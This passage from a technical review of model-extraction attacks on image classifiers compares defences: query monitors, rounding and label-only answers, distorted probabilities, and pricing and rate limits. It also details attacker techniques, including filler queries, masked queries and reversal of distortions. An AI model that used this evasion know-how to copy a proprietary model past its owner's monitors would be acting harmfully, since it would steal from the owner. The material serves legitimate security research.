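On the first three victims, PRADA flagged the photograph attacks about as often as it flagged honest customers, or less often. Yao and colleagues also report that it detected no attacks in batches of 50, but that comparison is unfair because PRADA runs its test only once it has more than 100 distances.

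### Checking whether each image belongs

Knockoff Nets has a different weakness, which is that its photographs are usually unrelated to the victim's task. Atli and colleagues built a filter to catch such photographs before they reach the victim. They froze the weights of a ResNet-101 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new final layer to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. Training takes minutes on an ordinary processor. They tested the filter using 10,000 other ImageNet photographs to represent the attacker's queries and the victim's test images to represent honest ones.

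| Victim's task | Attack queries caught | Honest queries passed | Attack queries caught by the best older method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 63% | 56% | 13% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% | 43% |
| Eye disease in diabetics | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 91% |

The last column gives the best result from three general methods for detecting out-of-domain images, each set to pass 95% of legitimate queries. Two of the methods use the victim model's probabilities, and the third measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest class.

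The filter works almost perfectly for retina images and traffic signs, which look nothing like typical ImageNet photographs. For the general-purpose Caltech classifier, it would be useless in practice, because it rejects 44% of legitimate queries and still misses more than a third of the attack queries. Caltech and ImageNet share many classes, so their photographs often show the same things. The training procedure may have made the filter's errors worse. Atli and colleagues left out the victim's images of any class that also appears in ImageNet, so the filter was never trained to accept those images as legitimate.

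Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, object that the filter needs access to the attacker's dataset. This is only partly fair, because Atli and colleagues also tested the filter on 20,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection it had not been trained on, and got nearly the same results. But OpenImages and ImageNet are both large collections of ordinary photographs, so the test doesn't show how the filter would handle generated images or more specialised pictures.

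Even with a filter that is 99% accurate, one flagged image isn't enough reason to block an account. Suppose 1,000 of every million queries come from attackers. The filter catches 990 of them, but it also flags 9,990 honest queries, so 91% of its alarms are false. Counting alarms by account works much better, since about 99% of an attacker's queries would raise an alarm, compared with 1% of a customer's. An advantage of judging each query alone is that attackers can't evade the filter by spreading their queries over many accounts.

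### The limit for in-domain attackers

If the attacker's images come from the same distribution as the victim's training data, such a filter has no difference to detect. Atli and colleagues argue that its results would then drop to 50%, no better than chance, and that the same limitation applies to every method that looks for out-of-domain queries. They did not test this case, but the Caltech result shows that the filter gets worse as the two sets of images become more alike.

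The 50% figure applies when the owner tries to train a filter to separate two identical kinds of image. The existing traffic-sign filter flags 1% of honest queries, so an owner who kept it instead would also flag about 1% of the attacker's queries, and honest customers would notice no change.

The argument also covers detectors that examine many queries together. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the attacker's images and a customer's, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of images. If an account sends n independent queries, then for any detector

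|P(alarm for attacker) − P(alarm for customer)| ≤ nΔ

When Δ is zero, the detector raises an alarm equally often for the attacker and for honest customers, however many queries it sees. When Δ is 0.01, the two alarm rates can differ by at most one percentage point after one query, but could differ by up to 50 points after 50 queries. An attacker whose images are only similar to the customers' may therefore escape detection at first and be caught later. However, honest customers also differ from one another, so a detector sensitive enough to catch this attacker may also flag a customer with an unusual camera.

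An in-domain attacker could still stand out by sending an unusual number of queries, or by choosing the images on which the copy is least certain. The attacker can easily avoid the second by choosing images at random, and loses little by doing so.

Measuring what an account could have learned from its queries also fails to separate attackers from honest customers. When Yao and colleagues ran the extraction monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues with a neural network instead of a decision tree, it gave high readings for honest customers, because a network learns best from the ordinary in-domain queries they send.

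### Comparing recent queries with the training data

Pal and colleagues' detector, VarDetect, looks at an account's last 100 queries as a group. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers (here 32) from which a second part of the network can roughly rebuild it. They trained it to place the victim's training images around one point in the compressed space and noisy versions of the same images around another. VarDetect then compares the user's compressed queries A with the compressed training images B by their maximum mean discrepancy:

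MMD(A, B) = ‖ average of φ(a) over A − average of φ(b) over B ‖

φ turns each compressed image into a much longer list of features, so sets with different distributions generally have different average features. If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, VarDetect raises an alarm.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect against attackers who sent random pixels, altered seed images or ImageNet photographs, each limited to 100,000 queries. VarDetect blocked an attacker once the discrepancy passed 0.25. The table shows the accuracy of the copied models with and without VarDetect for the last two attacks.

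| Victim | ImageNet photographs | Altered seed images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | 81.10% → 12.24% | 84.66% → 75.50% |
| Traffic signs | 93.96% → 6.74% | 90.44% → 54.07% |
| House numbers | 92.57% → 15.67% | 71.12% → 41.38% |

Attackers who used ImageNet photographs got almost nothing. Those who altered seed images kept much more, probably because they started with real in-domain images, which VarDetect accepts.

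The threshold also determines which customers the owner can serve. At 0.25, VarDetect flagged users of the clothing and traffic-sign models who sent images from related classes missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar signs. At 0.5, it accepted these users and still caught all three attacks. At 1.0, it missed the ImageNet photographs sent to the traffic-sign and house-number models.

An attacker can hide by mixing attack queries with in-domain images. On the clothing model, VarDetect caught attackers when 15% of their queries were part of the attack, but not when only 5% were. Pal and colleagues count the in-domain queries as overhead, but they are the most useful queries for an attacker who can collect new in-domain images. A detector that forces the attacker to send more of them may therefore improve the copy.

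Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect against an attacker who knew the autoencoder's weights and tried to nudge images towards the training data. The attack failed at every step size they tried, though they used only handwritten digits.

Pal and colleagues defined users with only in-domain images as honest, so no attacker in these experiments used only such images. VarDetect couldn't have caught such an attacker, because the discrepancy between two sets from the same distribution tends to zero as the sets grow.

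### Detectors based on similarity, hardness and features

SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) looks for pairs of queries that are suspiciously similar. Its encoder learns to give an image and a slightly altered version of it similar features, so altered copies of the same seed image stand out. In Yao and colleagues' tests with batches of 500 queries, SEAT caught 69–91% of the attacks that used altered seed images. It caught 45–65% of the attacks that used real photographs on three of the victim models, and none on the face classifier. Lower rates for real photographs are expected, since two different photographs needn't resemble each other.

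*HODA* (2021) measures how hard each query is for the victim to classify, using a sequence of classifiers saved during the victim's training. An image is easy if an early classifier already gives it its final label, and hard if its label keeps changing until late in training. HODA compares the mix of easy and hard queries from an account with the mix that honest customers send. Using 100 queries, it had a high success rate in detecting Knockoff Nets and two attacks that alter seed images. In-domain images chosen at random would have the same mix as a customer's queries, so HODA would not be able to detect an attack that used them.

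Yao and colleagues' own detector, FDINET, compares each query with training images inside the victim network. For each class, the owner picks K training images that the victim classifies with high confidence, called anchors. If the victim assigns a query x to class c, FDINET calculates

I(l, j) = ‖F_l(x) − F_l(a_j)‖

where F_l gives the features at layer l and a_j is the jth anchor of class c. For CIFAR-10, 100 anchors and five layers give 500 distances for each query. A small classifier decides from these whether the query is part of an attack, and FDINET raises an alarm if it flags too many queries in a batch.

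With batches of only 50 queries, FDINET detected 80–82% of the attacks that used photographs against the CIFAR-10 model and 84–100% of those against the other three victim models. In these tests, it flagged at most 4.1% of batches from honest users. It detected at least 97% of attacks that used images the attacker had generated.

FDINET would probably perform worse in practice than in these tests. Its classifier needs examples of suspicious images for training, and for three of the four victims, Yao and colleagues took these from the same collection as the attacker's photographs, though they used different pictures. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise the collection. FDINET's perfect score for detecting photographs was also on the traffic-sign victim, where the attack had failed. The copy's three best guesses there included the right class only 34% of the time. Detection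 was weakest on CIFAR-10, where the corresponding figure was 97%.

The CIFAR-10 test is the closest of these experiments to an in-domain attack, because the attacker's CINIC-10 pictures partly overlap with CIFAR-10. Yao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on FDINET. The attacker has a few of the victim's training images and a public network, and alters each query slightly so that its features in the public network match those of a training image. Detection of the photograph attacks on CIFAR-10 then fell to 32–64%. On traffic signs it stayed above 99%, so a public network doesn't always help the attacker.

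The attacker can also dilute the attack with benign-looking filler images, as with VarDetect. Evading FDINET this way took 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. Yao and colleagues report these figures as percentage increases, but their counts show that the attacker added 1.5 to 4.8 fillers per attack query. The fillers were again in-domain images, so an attacker could use the model's answers to them.

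The detectors date from 2018 to 2023, and none of the reported tests includes an attacker who sends only in-domain images.

| Detector | What it measures | Attackers in the reported tests | In-domain attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRADA | distances between an account's queries | altered seeds, noise with boundary search | not tested |
| Atli and colleagues' filter | whether each image resembles the training data | unrelated photographs | predicted to pass |
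| VarDetect | distribution of the last 100 queries | noise, altered seeds, unrelated photographs | counted as honest |
| SEAT | similar pairs of queries | altered seeds, related photographs, generated images | not tested by Yao and colleagues |
| HODA | mix of easy and hard queries | altered seeds, unrelated photographs | not among the reported attacks |
| FDINET | feature distances to training images | altered seeds, related photographs, generated images | only partial overlap |

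### A theorem about query monitors

A better detector might still catch what these miss. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer asks whether any monitor could guarantee protection. He uses "observational defence" to mean, roughly, one that tries to detect an attack by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from reconstructing the model.

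Karchmer proved that no efficient query monitor can both give honest users free access to a model and stop attackers from extracting it, if a small decision tree can compute the model and a standard cryptographic assumption holds. A "small" tree is one whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs, and an "efficient" monitor has a similar limit on its running time.

The assumption concerns a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone picks secret positions in a long string of bits. For each of many random strings, they reveal whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, but they flip some of the answers at random. The task is to find the positions. Ordinary linear algebra would be enough if no answers were flipped, but nobody knows a fast method that works when some are. The theorem assumes that even a method allowed considerably more than polynomial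 time would fail.

The proof relies on attacks whose queries look random to the monitor but are useful to the attacker. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) developed this technique, partly for companies that want an outside laboratory to run experiments without learning their purpose. For example, suppose a model takes four bits and returns 1 if an odd number of its secret positions, the first and fourth, contain a 1. The attacker wants to know whether the first position is secret. The query 1000 would reveal this, but a monitor might notice it because it is unusual.

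The attacker therefore starts by querying random strings, such as 1010 and 1101, for which the model returns 1 and 0. Adding these two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives the mask 0111. The attacker adds the mask to 1000 and sends the result, 1111, for which the model returns 0. For this kind of function, the answer to a sum of strings is the sum of their answers. Since 1000 is the sum of the three queried strings, its answer must be 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The attacker learns from this that the first position counts, without the monitor ever seeing the query 1000.

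In the full method, the strings are much longer, and the attacker also flips some bits of each mask at random. Only flips in secret positions spoil the decoded answer. Under the assumption, no efficient program can distinguish the masked queries from random strings. Decision trees are more complicated than this example, and the attacker can't decode each answer separately, but Canetti and Karchmer showed how to combine many answers to learn the tree.

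The theorem holds because the monitor can't distinguish the attacker's masked queries from random strings. If honest clients send random strings, a complete defence has to accept them, so it also has to accept the masked queries, and the attacker learns the model. A monitor that could tell the two apart would solve the puzzle that cryptographers believe is too hard. The attacker doesn't need to know which monitor the owner uses or adjust the queries during the attack.

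### What the theorem leaves open for images

The theorem doesn't prove that detection must fail for image classifiers. Nobody has shown that a small decision tree can compute a deep image network, and Canetti and Karchmer's result for trees assumes that inputs are uniformly random bits. Karchmer extended the technique to some distributions in which the bits are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, though only for functions that depend on very few of the bits. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend strongly on each other. A masked query built from random bits would look like static, and a monitor at an image service could reject it without rejecting honest customers' queries.

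The theorem rules out a guarantee against every efficient attacker, but a monitor can still catch particular attacks, as PRADA does with those that use altered seed images. The theorem also doesn't establish how many queries an attack on a real service would take.

Masked queries are useful only when a model is hard to learn from ordinary examples. Karchmer also showed that an observational defence could make such a model provably secure if the monitor limits clients to queries that look honest and nobody can efficiently learn the model from those queries. The MixMatch attack showed that image classifiers can be learned efficiently from such queries, so an attacker with suitable photographs doesn't need to disguise them.

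## Defences that change the answers

An owner who can't tell attackers from customers can change the answers everyone gets. The owner can leave information out, by rounding the probabilities or returning only a label, or distort the probabilities so that a copy trained on them learns the wrong thing. (Some owners also change a few answers to plant a watermark, which may later help prove theft.) Most of these defences keep the predicted class the same because customers need it, but an attacker can train a copy on the predicted class too.

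### Rounding the probabilities

An attacker can solve for the weights of a logistic regression because each exact probability p gives a linear equation in the weights, with ln(p / (1 − p)) on one side. Rounding the probabilities spoils these equations. If the victim's probabilities for two queries are 0.96 and 0.999, the logarithms are 3.18 and 6.91. Rounded to one decimal place, both probabilities become 1.0, the logarithms become infinite, and neither query gives a usable equation.

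Less extreme probabilities still give the attacker equations, but each equation contains an error. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) compares exact and noisy answers for a linear model. With exact answers, the attacker can recover the model perfectly from a fixed number of queries. If each answer contains an independent random error with variance σ², the attacker has to fit the weights by regression, and the copy's squared error after n queries is proportional to σ²/n. Rounding errors aren't random, but they probably have a similar effect when the queries are varied.

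Training a copy doesn't require exact probabilities. An answer of 62%, 27% and 11% rounds to 60%, 30% and 10%, which teaches the copy almost the same thing, and the small errors partly cancel out over thousands of images. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested this by sending 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, or a smaller version of it, to each of four victim models. Rounding to the nearest 10% lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on the everyday objects of Caltech and 8 on 200 bird species. The drop was probably largest for the birds because, with so many classes, most probabilities are below 5% and round to zero.

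### Returning only the top classes or the label

Atli and colleagues expect Knockoff Nets to do worse against commercial services that return only the top 10 or 20 classes. They didn't test this, and Jagielski and colleagues found that an attacker with ImageNet photographs copied an ImageNet classifier just as well from its top five probabilities as from all 1,000.

Removing the probabilities altogether has a larger effect, but one that varies greatly between victims. Atli and colleagues compared copies trained on full vectors with copies trained on labels:

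| Victim's task | Classes | Copy from probability vectors | Copy from labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

They attribute the differences to the number of classes, since a label withholds more probabilities when there are more classes. That fits the results for birds and everyday objects, but not CIFAR-10, where the copy lost 17.5 points with only ten classes. The results for copies made from vectors also differ from those in the main experiment, where the bird copy reached 70.9%, the CIFAR-10 copy 88.2% and the eye-disease copy only 53.5%. The paper doesn't explain why, so only the two figures within each row can be safely compared.

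Tang and colleagues found smaller drops. When the target model returned labels without probabilities, their bird copy fell from 71.28% to 49.10% and their CIFAR-10 copy from 87.32% to 83.51%. An attacker can partly reverse these drops by sending several shifted or rotated versions of each photograph and averaging the labels, which gives rough probabilities but takes more queries. This raised the bird copy to 53.33% and the CIFAR-10 copy to 86.16%.

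All these attackers used photographs from other collections. Returning only labels does little against an attacker who has in-domain data, whose copy is nearly as good without the probabilities.

Returning only labels also deprives customers of probabilities they may use to notice when an image is unlike those the model was trained on. Tang and colleagues tested this use by comparing the victim model's top probability on in-domain and out-of-domain images. A perfect test would always score the in-domain image higher. With labels alone, every image gets the same score, so the test is no better than chance.

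### Turning the copy's training around

An owner can return a full set of probabilities and still mislead the attacker by changing them. Prediction Poisoning, from the team that designed Knockoff Nets, chooses the changes by their effect on the copy's training. Write y for the victim's true answer, y′ for the answer it returns, and G(y) for the gradient that the copy's weights would get from training on y. The owner looks for

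the y′ that maximises the angle between G(y′) and G(y), subject to Σₖ |y′ₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε

where ε limits the total distortion. (The sum can never exceed 2.) Kariyappa and Qureshi's *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes the returned answer as a weighted average of the true one and a "poisoning" distribution, with the owner setting the weight.

Suppose the victim gives an image 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 10% for truck, and the partly trained copy gives 50%, 30% and 20%. With the cross-entropy loss, each training step pushes the copy's logits in the direction of the victim's answer minus the copy's prediction. The true answer pushes them in the direction (+20, −10, −10), so the copy becomes more confident that the image shows a cat.

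With ε = 0.5, the owner can return 45%, 32.5% and 22.5% instead. The push is then −5, +2.5 and +2.5, in exactly the opposite direction to the true one. A customer still sees "cat" as the most likely class, but the attacker's copy becomes less confident about a correct prediction. In practice the owner can't see the copy and has to estimate its gradients with a stand-in network, so the reversal is rarely this exact.

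*How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) introduced gradient redirection, which replaces the angle with the inner product of the two gradients, G(y′)·G(y). The inner product is linear in y′, so the owner can find the best distortion exactly, whereas Prediction Poisoning uses a heuristic search.

Gradient redirection's exact solution doesn't seem to protect the victim any better than Prediction Poisoning. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both defences in *MISLEADER*, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, against Truong and colleagues' data-free attack. The copy's accuracy fell from 87.36% to 78.06% with Prediction Poisoning and to 79.33% with gradient redirection. Neither lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 0.4 points. But against a data-free attack that uses only labels, the copy's accuracy was 84.67% without a defence and above 84% with either one, because the defences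 hardly changed the labels.

### Making the wrong classes look likely

Tang and colleagues' defence, ModelGuard, comes in two versions. The simpler one, ModelGuard-W, needs no stand-in for the copy. It looks for

the y′ that minimises Σₖ y′ₖ log yₖ

subject to the same limit on distortion and the condition that the top class stays the same. The logarithm is most negative for the class the victim considers least likely, so the defence moves probability there. In the example, it would take 25 points from cat and give them to truck, returning 45%, 20% and 35%. The objective is linear, so standard software finds the optimum.

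When the attacker trains on these answers as they are, with ε = 1, the bird copy's accuracy falls from 71.28% to 32.14% and the CIFAR-10 copy's from 87.32% to 75.06%. But an attacker who discards the probabilities and trains only on the labels gets 49.10% and 83.51%, the same as if the owner had returned only labels.

### Lying only to suspicious users

Kariyappa and Qureshi's own defence, adaptive misinformation, can change the label as well. It checks whether each query is out-of-domain and, if so, replaces the answer with one from a second network that the owner has trained to be wrong. That network's training loss is

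−log(1 − mₖ(x)), where k is the true class

and mₖ(x) is the probability it gives to that class, so the loss is smallest when the network rules out the right answer. The owner also trains the victim with an extra collection of unrelated images to help it recognise out-of-domain queries.

In Tang and colleagues' tests, adaptive misinformation lowered the accuracy of the copied bird classifier to 52.09%. When the attacker discarded the probabilities and used only the labels, accuracy fell to 27.27% because many of the labels were false. Honest users lost 0.8 to 1.5 points of accuracy across the four victim models, and they lose more when the check is stricter. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which describes a label-only attack, reports that a CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy dropped from 91.56% to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% as the threshold for treating a query as legitimate rose.

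### Recovering the original answers

A distorted answer may still contain all the information in the original. An attacker who knows which defence the owner uses can run it on made-up probability vectors, see what comes out, and learn to reverse it.

An attack called D-DAE uses neural networks to undo a defence's changes to the victim model's answers. The attacker trains small models, distorts their answers as the victim would, and trains another network to turn the distorted answers back into the originals. The attacker then applies this network to the victim's answers and trains the copy on the result.

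Tang and colleagues propose a more direct method. The attacker builds a large table of possible true answers, each paired with its distorted version. For each answer from the victim, the attacker finds all the entries with nearly the same distorted version and averages their true answers. If the table contained every possible true answer in proportion to how often it occurs, this average would have the lowest expected squared error of any guess.

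The table shows how accurate the copies of the bird classifier were when the attacker used the answers as given, kept only the labels, or tried to recover the original answers. The victim model's accuracy was 82.19%.

| Defence | As given | Labels kept | D-DAE | Lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.28% | 49.10% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| Rounding | 63.27% | 49.10% | 46.10% | 66.33% |
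| Labels only | 49.10% | 49.10% | 48.88% | 33.76% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 49.90% | 49.10% | 60.94% | 71.16% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 52.09% | 27.27% | 39.09% | 71.61% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.14% | 49.10% | 23.11% | 67.69% |
| ModelGuard-S | 52.97% | 49.10% | 45.51% | 55.56% |

An attacker using the lookup table did as well against Prediction Poisoning and adaptive misinformation as against no defence. ModelGuard-W kept less than four points of its protection.

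However, the lookup table was built using the true answers, which a real attacker wouldn't know. A table covering every possible answer for 200 classes would be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues filled it only with vectors close to each true answer. D-DAE doesn't need the true answers. It recovered about half of what the bird copy had lost to Prediction Poisoning, but made the copy worse when the defence was adaptive misinformation or ModelGuard-W. The last column is best read as a worst case for the owner.

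On CIFAR-10, the choice of defence makes little difference. The best attack on each defence in the table produced a copy with 85.4% to 87.4% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for the best attack on an undefended victim. Tang and colleagues conclude that no defence can do much to protect a ten-class model if the defence has to leave the predicted class unchanged.

### Answers that can't be recovered

ModelGuard-S, the second version of ModelGuard, makes recovery impossible by giving many different true answers the same replacement. It keeps a list of stored answers for each class and handles a query in three steps:

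1. The victim calculates the true answer y and its top class.
2. If no stored answer for that class is within a distance ε of y, the defence adds y to the end of the list. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, as before.
3. The user gets the first answer in the list that is within ε of y.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and the first cat image gets 70%, 20% and 10%, which the defence stores and returns. A second cat image has a true answer of 55%, 15% and 30%. This is at a distance of 0.4 from the stored answer, so the user gets 70%, 20% and 10% again. A third has a true answer of 40%, 25% and 35%, at a distance of 0.6, so the defence stores and returns that answer too.

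Returning the first match rather than the nearest gives the attacker less information. If the defence returned the nearest, the second image would get a different answer when sent again, because the third image's answer is closer. The attacker could infer from the change that the true answer lies between the two stored ones. When Tang and colleagues tested the nearest-match version by sending 50,000 queries twice, up to 2,443 answers changed. Averaging the answers from the two rounds reduced the attacker's error on the changed answers by 31% to 46%.

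The protection rests on a bound from information theory. Let Y be the true answers to N queries about C classes, Ŷ the returned answers, and R(Ŷ) the attacker's best reconstruction. Then

E‖R(Ŷ) − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h(Y|Ŷ) / NC)

where h(Y|Ŷ) is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the true answers remain after the attacker has seen the returned ones. (The probabilities in each answer sum to 1, so one of the C numbers has to be left out for the entropy to be finite.)

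If the attacker knows only that a single probability lies in an interval of width w, with every value equally likely, then h = ln w and the bound is w²/17.1. The best guess is the midpoint, and its expected squared error is w²/12, above the bound. If each returned answer could have come from only one true answer, the entropy would be minus infinity and the bound zero, so a defence can distort answers heavily and still fail.

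The bound applies to the probabilities and doesn't limit the accuracy of the copy, and the attacker still gets correct labels. In practice, ModelGuard-S protects about as well as returning only labels. The best attack on it produced a copy of the bird classifier with 55.56% accuracy, compared with 53.33% when the victim returned only labels. For the other three victims, the copy's accuracy was half a point to one and a half points lower under ModelGuard-S than with labels only. ModelGuard-S is better for customers because the probabilities remain useful. With ε up to 0.75, the victim's top probability still ranked an in-domain image above an out-of-domain one at least 80% of the time.

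### Reversing the gradient completely

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, combine a monitor with a stronger distortion. The monitor resembles the coverage score for decision trees, but works on a two-dimensional map of the victim's features and so avoids multiplying thousands of ranges. The training images of each class form a cluster on the map, and the owner draws a circle around its centre with a radius d equal to the images' average distance from it. Each new query inside this region covers a small circle of its own. The monitor adds up the share of the region that the queries have covered:

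coverage = Σᵢ (r · sᵢ)² / d²

Here r sets the size of the small circles. The weight sᵢ falls from 0.92 for a query at the centre to 0.5 at the edge, because central images are more useful for training a copy. The monitor skips a query that overlaps an earlier one.

Once coverage passes a threshold, 20% in the main experiments, QUEEN returns answers that reverse the copy's gradient. If c is the average prediction of several stand-in networks, the returned answer is

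y′ = 2c − y

or the valid set of probabilities that points most nearly in the same direction. In the cat example this gives 30%, 40% and 30%, which pushes the copy by −20, +10 and +10. The push is as strong as the true one and exactly opposite, but the top class is now dog. For queries outside the central region, QUEEN makes a milder change that keeps the label.

An attacker who trained on QUEEN's altered answers as given got a CIFAR-10 copy with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, compared with 87.42% for the same attack on an undefended victim. Keeping only the labels raised the copy's accuracy to 81.17%, and using the lookup table raised it to 84.24%. Against the attacker who used the lookup table, QUEEN lowered the copy's accuracy by about three points. It lowered the victim's own accuracy for honest users by almost as much, from 92.74% to 90.01%.

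Chen and colleagues report that QUEEN beats ModelGuard, but they tested only ModelGuard-W because they say it is better than ModelGuard-S in most cases. That holds for simple attacks, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments, ModelGuard-S did better on all four victim models when the attacker chose the best attack available. QUEEN was faster than Prediction Poisoning on Chen and colleagues' computer, where 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries took 1.28 seconds without a defence, 4.28 with QUEEN and 30.76 with Prediction Poisoning.

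### What in-domain attackers receive

Adaptive misinformation has to answer in-domain queries truthfully, because those are what customers send. An attacker with photographs from the same distribution therefore gets false answers only as often as a customer does. On Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 victim model, the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 93.70% to 92.42%, so an in-domain attacker would train on labels of about that accuracy. In published tests, the defence greatly reduces the accuracy of the attacker's copy when the attacker sends unrelated photographs.

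QUEEN doesn't check whether an image is in-domain. An attacker who sends many typical images of a class would soon trigger it, but a busy customer would too, because the customer's images cover the same region of the map. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested an attacker with images from the victim's own distribution.

Cheng and colleagues designed MISLEADER to work without assuming that attackers' images are unusual. Instead of altering the victim's answers one at a time, the owner replaces the victim V with a new model D that gives good answers but is hard to imitate. The owner trains D against a simulated copy C:

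min over D, max over C, of E[L(V(x), D(x))] − λ · E[L(C(x̃), D(x̃))]

L measures disagreement between two models, x is a training image and x̃ is an altered training image, such as a cropped, distorted or greyscale one. The first term keeps D close to the victim on ordinary images. The second rewards D for disagreeing with the simulated copy on the altered images, while the copy trains to agree with D. The owner trains three such models with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities. Cheng and colleagues chose different architectures because a copy does best when it has the same design as the model it imitates.

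MISLEADER greatly reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 copies made by data-free attacks, and those of copies made with Knockoff Nets:

| Victim's data | Attack | No defence | MISLEADER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | data-free, vectors | 87.36% | 40.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | data-free, labels | 84.67% | 71.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 85.39% | 54.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | data-free, vectors | 58.72% | 15.28% |
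| CIFAR-100 | data-free, labels | 72.57% | 55.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | Knockoff Nets | 53.04% | 28.76% |

The three models together scored 95.46% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the victim's 94.91%, so customers lose no accuracy, but the owner has to run three networks for each query. MISLEADER also lowered the label-only copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 13 points, while Prediction Poisoning and gradient redirection lowered it by less than one.

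These results don't show that MISLEADER stops an in-domain attacker. Cheng and colleagues say that the Knockoff Nets images came from a distribution similar to the victim's training data, but don't say which images they used. The same attack on an undefended handwritten-digit classifier produced a copy with only 90.18% accuracy, which is low for such an easy task if the attacker really had similar digits. They also didn't test attacks that try to recover the original answers, or an attacker who uses real photographs and only labels.

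The training objective suggests that in-domain attackers would do well. Its first term makes D agree with the victim on ordinary images, which are what an in-domain attacker sends. More than 95% of the returned labels are correct, so a network trained on 50,000 such images should be a good classifier, whether or not it resembles D on other inputs. Cheng and colleagues prove a theorem for the case where the attacker's images and the owner's have the same distribution, but it bounds only the gap between the objective measured on a finite sample and its true value. It doesn't establish a minimum error for the copy.

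### How much protection a loss of usefulness can buy

Xian and colleagues compare defences by plotting how often customers get the right answer against how often the copy matches the victim. In one of their simulations, the victim is a simple two-class model with three inputs, and the owner flips the labels in stripes on both sides of the decision boundary. Customers got the right label for 86% of queries, while the copy matched the victim 92% of the time, so the defence hurt customers more than the attacker. With wider stripes and queries mostly from one class, the result was much better for the owner, as customers got the right label 98% of the time and the copy matched the victim 90% of the time.

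The Model Privacy framework of Wang and colleagues turns this comparison into definitions. For a model f that outputs a number, the utility loss is the average squared error that the defence adds to the answers:

U = E[(1/n) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − ỹᵢ)²]

where ỹᵢ is the answer the user receives for query xᵢ. The privacy level is the expected squared error of the copy when the attacker uses the best method from a given set and the model is the hardest one for that method. Wang and colleagues compare only defences with the same utility loss, since an owner could always protect a model by returning nothing but noise.

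Two defences with the same utility loss can differ greatly in how well they protect a model. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and its owner accepts errors of $5,000. If the errors are random and independent, an attacker can reduce them to about $500 by averaging the answers for 100 similar houses. If the owner instead adds $5,000 to every answer, the copy stays wrong by $5,000 however many queries the attacker sends. However, an attacker who knows a few true prices can estimate this shift and subtract it. The method also fails for classifiers if the owner adds the same amount to every logit, because the softmax probabilities stay the same.

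Wang and colleagues mostly assume the in-domain case, where attackers and honest users send queries from the same distribution. For this case, they prove a limit on defences against attackers who build their copy with nearest neighbours, a method that predicts by averaging the answers to the most similar earlier queries. If the attacker sends enough queries, no defence can raise the copy's squared error above a constant multiple of U, so a defence can't harm the copy much more than it harms customers.

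For images, the proof requires impractically many queries. It needs n^(2/d) · U to be large, where d is the number of input dimensions. With U = 0.01 and d = 26, the upper end of Pope and colleagues' estimate for CIFAR-10, this takes far more than 10²⁶ queries. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for models with few inputs.

An owner who knows the attacker's method can sometimes get much more protection for the same loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues' Order Disguise defence targets attackers who fit a polynomial and choose its degree automatically. The owner adds errors to the answers that look like a higher-degree term, so the attacker chooses a polynomial that is too complicated and makes large errors on new inputs. Under certain conditions, the ratio of the copy's error to the customers' error grows without limit as the number of queries increases. But the guarantee holds only while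 the attacker uses that method. QUEEN's distortion likewise targets an attacker who trains on the probabilities as given, and most of its effect disappeared when the attacker switched to labels.

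## Raising the cost of queries with prices, account checks and computation

An owner can instead give accurate answers but make it hard to collect many of them. The burden on users is then mainly money, time or computation. These defences most hinder attackers who need millions of queries. An attacker with in-domain images may need only a few thousand, and a charge high enough to deter that attacker could also drive customers away.

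### Prices, rate limits and identity checks

At Google's rate of $1.50 per thousand images, the MixMatch attack on CIFAR-10, with 4,000 queries, would cost about $6, and Truong and colleagues' data-free attack, with 20 million, would cost about $30,000. If the owner charged 4 cents per image, the price of a human label, an attacker with in-domain images would gain nothing by querying the model instead of paying people to label them, but customers would pay about 27 times as much.

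A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the in-domain attack takes four days and the data-free attack almost 55 years. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish the data-free attack in 20 days, so rate limits help only if accounts are hard to get. Owners can make accounts harder to get by checking who their customers are and how they pay.

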